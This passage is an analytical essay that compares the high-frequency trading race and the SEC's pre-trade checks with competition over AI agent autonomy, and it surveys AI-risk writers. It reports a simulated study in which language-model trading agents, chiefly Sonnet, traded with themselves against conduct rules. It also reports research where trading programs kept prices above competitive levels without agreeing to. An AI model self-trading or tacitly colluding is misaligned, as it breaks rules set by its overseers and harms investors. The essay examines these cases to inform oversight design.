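The best argument against any of these remedies is that the race costs each investor very little. Sniping in London added about 53 pence to a £10,000 trade, according to Aquilina and colleagues. Sellers in Taiwan pay a tax of 30 basis points, so even a one-basis-point rise in trading costs after the switch would be small by comparison. Spreads are also far narrower than they were when people ran the market, and redesigning every exchange would be expensive and risky.

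Some investment in speed has also been useful, though it seems to have helped most when markets were slow. In studies that Indriawan and colleagues cite, effective spreads fell by 10 percent after a faster trading system opened in Japan, and by 2 percent when market makers in Sweden could buy a better connection. When two of the NYSE's exchanges moved to a faster platform more recently, Zhu found no significant improvement in trading costs or in how well prices reflected news, while high-frequency activity rose slightly.

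A small cost per trade can also add up. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, although part of that is only a transfer from investors to fast firms. The Taiwan results suggest that the argument for keeping continuous trading is strongest for quiet stocks and weakest for busy ones. A regulator could therefore try batches in a few dozen busy stocks on all exchanges at once, much as exchanges tested new price bands in stages. No exchange would lose orders by going first, and researchers could compare those stocks with similar ones that still traded continuously.

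## Is this history a good guide to competition over AI autonomy?

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often point to trading, because it is one of the few fields where competing firms already let software make fast decisions that can lose a lot of money. Some conclude that competition forced firms to automate and weakened their safeguards. Others conclude that a binding rule for every broker restored those safeguards without ending automated trading.

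Speed forced market makers in busy stocks to stop approving orders by hand, and some brokers dropped their checks to please fast customers. The SEC then required every broker to check orders, although some set limits too high to block anything. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Whether competition over them will follow the same course depends on how closely their work resembles sending a stock order.

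### Four versions of the comparison

The military analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, used the market plunge of May 2010 to warn about weapons that choose their own targets. His argument has three parts:

1. A complex system will eventually fail in a way nobody foresaw. If each failure sets off the next one quickly, people can't step in before serious damage. Scharre takes this idea from Charles Perrow's work on accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators needed 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.
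2. Competition makes failures harder to foresee, because rivals hide their programs from one another and can't test how they will interact.
3. Copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once, while people tend to make different ones.

Scharre also notes that trading has an advantage over war, because regulators can impose circuit breakers on a stock market but nobody can call a time-out in a war. He repeated the contrast in Foreign Policy (2018), where he warned of a "flash war". His book *Army of None* also retells Knight's accident, according to a review by AI and Faith. The accident is a good example of the point about copies, because after staff removed the new code from seven servers, all eight could send the same unwanted orders. It is a poor example of the point about rivals, since the fault lay inside one firm.

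In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue more broadly that competition will push companies and governments to hand over decisions even when all of them would prefer less automation. They use the 2010 plunge as a model for war, in which two countries' automated defenses could answer a false alarm with real attacks before anyone could intervene. Their examples of companies cutting corners are the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Bhopal gas leak, none of which involves trading. They expect companies that refuse to use AI to lose out like a clothing maker that kept its manual looms. This argument about cost fits the trading record better than one about speed would, because brokers were replacing floor brokers with programs to save money before the race reached microseconds.

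Lewis Hammond and his co-authors connect speed and control most directly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They write that competition makes it necessary to use trading programs that act much faster than their overseers, which leaves people less able to react when something goes wrong. They treat the 2010 plunge as a feedback loop among such programs and expect more of these loops as fast AI agents spread. They are right that competition made fast programs necessary for market makers and snipers, but a pension fund could still take an afternoon to decide what to buy.

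Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They cite the 2010 plunge as a case where regulators put new curbs on automation after it contributed to harm. They write that companies in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing manufacturing often competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. They accept one part of the pessimistic reading. They expect that a company that requires a person to approve every action of an AI system will either end up with rubber-stamp approvals or lose business to a less safe rival. They prefer audits, live monitoring and automatic stops. Trading firms reached a similar arrangement, in which people set the limits and software applies them.

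The writers disagree partly because they have different competitions in mind, since Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. In the invented example of two brokers, making each one pay for all of its customers' mistakes was enough to make both check orders. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because they think the alternative is a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Those leaders would suffer the full consequences of a disaster and still take the gamble, so a fine or a liability law would not stop them. They would need an agreement that each side could trust the other to keep. The optimistic reading therefore applies to companies under one government and is of little use for predicting how rival armies would behave.

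### Where the comparisons stretch the record

Narayanan and Kapoor cite circuit breakers as an example of the curbs that followed the flash crash of May 2010. Exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, and only the pauses for single stocks were new. The SEC had also proposed its market-access rule before the flash crash, so in that case regulation partly preceded the disaster.

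*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control. The market fell in minutes, but the move to automated trading had taken years, and by then the programs were deeply embedded. The timing is accurate, since Getco began trading in 1999. But "loss of control" is too strong a term for the crash, because a five-second pause was enough to steady the futures market.

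On the optimistic side, *From Firms to Computation* (2025) compares circuit breakers and position limits to "graduated sanctions", the economist Elinor Ostrom's term for penalties that grow with repeated or more serious violations. The comparison is loose, because a circuit breaker stops every trader, even those who did nothing wrong, and a position limit blocks an order without punishing anyone. The work also claims that firms with transparent oversight have fewer flash crashes, but it supports this with a proposal for stricter oversight of large traders rather than measurements. Nobody has published a count of bad orders that could settle the question.

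### What made stock orders easy to check

Four features of stock trading made the market-access rule workable. The table gives a rough judgment of how far three kinds of AI agent share them.

| Feature | Agents that buy goods | Agents that write code | Agents that run computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has numbers that a program can check | Mostly | Rarely | For some commands |
| Every action must pass through a licensed firm | Often | No | Rarely |
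| Losses show within minutes and fall largely on the firm | Partly | Seldom | Outages show quickly, leaks may not |
| A regulator already has authority | Partly | In some industries | In some industries |

A broker's program can calculate the exposure from an order for 4,000 shares at $10.02 without knowing why the customer wants them. Checks on purchases of goods can work in a similar way. Suppose a household lets a shopping agent spend $500 a month and asks it for a kettle, but the agent keeps ordering the same $40 toaster. The spending limit would stop it after 12 toasters, and a check for repeated orders could stop it after one, but neither would detect that the agent was buying the wrong item.

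Computer code has no comparable number. The length of a change is a poor guide to its danger, since Knight's loss came from one reused flag and one server that a technician missed. The new code worked properly on the seven servers that had it, so testing that code alone would have found nothing wrong. Programmers can write tests, and for critical software they can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. But someone has to write the tests or the specification for each program, so a regulator could not give every company the same short list of checks, as the SEC did.

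Agents that run computer systems fall in between. A company could limit an agent to restarting 5 of its 100 servers an hour, and a program could enforce that limit on every command. But a command that opens a private database to the public has no size to measure, and it could do far more harm than restarting a server.

### Who could stand at the gate?

The SEC could rely on brokers because the law already let only registered broker-dealers join a stock exchange. Shopping agents face a partly similar check, because a bank or card company must approve most payments and can refuse them. But Aldridge describes new technical standards that let AI agents pay for things and prove their identity to one another. If many payments moved to systems with no licensed company in the middle, that check would disappear.

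No one needs a license to write or run a program. The company that provides an AI model could act as a gatekeeper, since it handles every request to a model on its servers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is enough, because the model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. Their example is an email that persuades people to click a link, which could be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. The provider has the same problem as a single stock exchange that sees only some of a customer's orders. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers. Partly for this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that any attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading will constantly erode.

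When an agent runs a company's own systems, the company is the natural one to control its access. It can follow the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. This is good practice, but the firm is still checking itself. The SEC refused to let customers run their own pre-trade controls, and Knight's staff concluded that their firm complied with a rule it was breaking. Some workplaces have stronger controls, which still work if the AI model is wrong. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of the security of AI trading systems, lists safety protocols and human approval of hazardous steps as the controls for scientific laboratories.

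### Who pays, and how soon?

Knight lost its money within an hour, and every other broker could see what a missing limit might cost. Software faults often take much longer to appear. Power Peg sat broken on Knight's servers for seven years before it did any harm. When a company sells faulty code, its customers may also bear most of the damage. Shopping mistakes are easier to deal with, because a household soon notices a wrong order and can often return it.

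Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between cars and social media. People can usually trace a crash to a particular vehicle, and its maker suffers for it. The harms attributed to social media are much harder to trace, so customers and regulators have put less pressure on the companies. By this reasoning, an agent that brings down a hospital's computers is like the car, and one that slowly fills a company's software with hidden weaknesses is more like social media.

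A rule can work even when the losses fall outside the firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Knight alongside the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight control relied on one sensor although the plane had two. Two crashes killed 346 people, so the worst losses fell on passengers and crews. Regulators grounded the planes for about 20 months and let them return only after Boeing had made the system compare both sensors and limited its repeated activation. That limit resembles a pre-trade check on repeated orders. Regulators could enforce it by keeping every plane grounded until Boeing complied, which suggests that having a regulator that can withhold approval matters more than who bears the loss.

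The same work draws four controls from Knight's accident: verify new software on every server, delete unused code, respond to alerts, and automatically restore the previous version when something fails. Automatic restoration would have been dangerous that morning, because Knight spread the fault by restoring the previous version. The list also lacks a limit on total exposure, which would have worked whatever the cause. An AI agent needs such a limit too, because its owner can't predict every mistake it might make.

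Finally, the SEC needed no new law to write its rule. Narayanan and Kapoor favor regulating AI separately in each industry because many agencies already have such powers. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices that contain AI. They also believe the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its license. But no agency is the obvious regulator of a program that writes code for every industry. An agency that has the authority to write a rule may also not adopt one. The CFTC withdrew its plan for automated futures trading after five years of objections, and the SEC dropped its attempt to extend its technology rules to large brokers.

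### Language models that place trades

Trading has all four features, whether a person or a machine chooses the order. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that brokers have begun to let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. The market-access rule applies to orders that a broker-dealer sends to an exchange, whether a person, an ordinary algorithm or a language model made the decision. An agent's order for US stocks must pass the same checks on price, size, duplication and exposure as any other order. Those checks don't cover whether the customer wanted the trade. If someone asks an agent to buy $1,000 of one company's shares and it buys shares in another company with a similar name, the order could still pass because it is small, correctly priced and within the limit.

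No published count shows how many orders come from language models, or how often they go wrong. To study this, Nandi and colleagues gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, ordinary trading jobs in a simulated market. They ran 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Once a minute the model saw the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and chose its next orders. In some sessions its job was to buy a fixed amount, and in others it was to act as a market maker while keeping its holdings within a limit.

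Checks in front of the market could reject an order that was too large, an order at too many different prices, or an order that would trade with one of the model's own. A stricter version also capped the total of its waiting orders. Some models received one extra sentence reminding them about proper conduct. These are the results for market making, in which a lot is the simulator's unit of trading:

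| Model and instructions | Checks | Sessions in which it traded with itself | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | All | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | All | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | All | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
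| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | All | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The study's surveillance rules detected only one kind of misconduct, self-trading, and neither model did it in the buying task. The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-trading but did not eliminate it. Haiku rarely broke the rule even without the reminder, and it traded less when reminded. The checks prevented all self-trading because they rejected any order that would have matched one of the model's own.

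Nandi and colleagues warn against reading those zeros as proof that the models behaved well. The checks blocked the orders that the surveillance would have flagged, including 16 from Sonnet. A broker would have to read its log of rejected orders, not just its completed trades, to learn what the agent had tried to do. Search programs in the same study also found trading patterns that the surveillance rules missed, so passing a fixed set of rules is weak evidence of good conduct.

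The checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15 percent across both sets of instructions. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 would have put it at too many different prices, and only 9 broke the cap on its total. A model that decides once a minute gains nothing by skipping a check that takes 10 microseconds, so speed, the old reason for dropping checks, doesn't apply to agents like these. But a broker with looser limits would let its customers' agents trade more, and that kind of competition led some brokers to set limits too high after 2011.

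The study is a limited guide to real trading because its market was simple, its checks only partly match those in the SEC's rule, and it tested two models from one company. Its results support the claim that a check outside the model is more dependable than an instruction to it, but they are weaker evidence of how often real agents would misbehave.

### When many agents do the same thing

Checks on each order protect the market less when many agents react alike. Hammond and his co-authors worry that a few AI models may soon make decisions for large numbers of agents that seem independent. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 400 simulated agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent, although nobody had attacked or tampered with them. In US stocks, market-wide circuit breakers would normally halt trading twice during a fall that deep, giving people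 time to step in.

Agents can also harm a market without causing a crash. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes research in which trading programs that learned by trial and error kept their profits above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Prices then reflected less of what the programs knew, and trading became harder. Every order the programs placed could pass a broker's checks.

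According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the new danger is that fast feedback loops could appear outside high-frequency trading. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents are told to buy the cheapest kettle, and one store cuts its $30 price by 10 cents. All 10,000 order there within a minute, although the store has only 500 kettles. Pricing agents at other stores detect that their sales have stopped and cut their own prices, and the shopping agents switch again. Each purchase is far below any sensible spending limit. Stock exchanges have price bands and trading halts for such moments, but online shops have no shared system that could pause them all.

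### The rules of 2010 and the proposals of 2026

Before the SEC acted, Lime Brokerage, Getco and other firms asked for one standard that would bind their competitors too. In 2026, AI developers have also asked for common rules. As in 2010, the request alone doesn't show whether a company wants to burden its rivals or is losing business to less careful competitors.

In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies reached a voluntary accord. Its closest equivalent in the trading story is the mostly advisory guidance from the NYSE and the brokers' self-regulatory body, which did not stop unfiltered access from spreading. A company that follows a voluntary accord while a rival ignores it is like the one careful broker in the invented example, which lost most of the fees to its rival. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about voluntary commitments to test models before release, which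 they think could give defenders extra time to prepare for new capabilities if companies carried them out well.

Illinois has gone further by passing a binding audit law, but a state law may have the same weakness as Nasdaq's access rule, which covered only one exchange while customers could trade on others. How much this matters depends on whether developers elsewhere must obey the law to do business in Illinois. By early October, the White House accord had not led to any binding federal duty.

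Outside audits would address one of Knight's failures, because the firm had checked itself. But audits happen only from time to time, while the market-access rule also requires a check on every order before it can do harm.

The SEC's rule also applied to brokers, not to the people who wrote trading software. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring the companies that carry out an agent's instructions, such as banks, online shops and cloud-computing providers, to set limits that the agent's owner could not loosen. This would work much better for payments than for code, and companies that set their own limits would again be tempted to set them too high.
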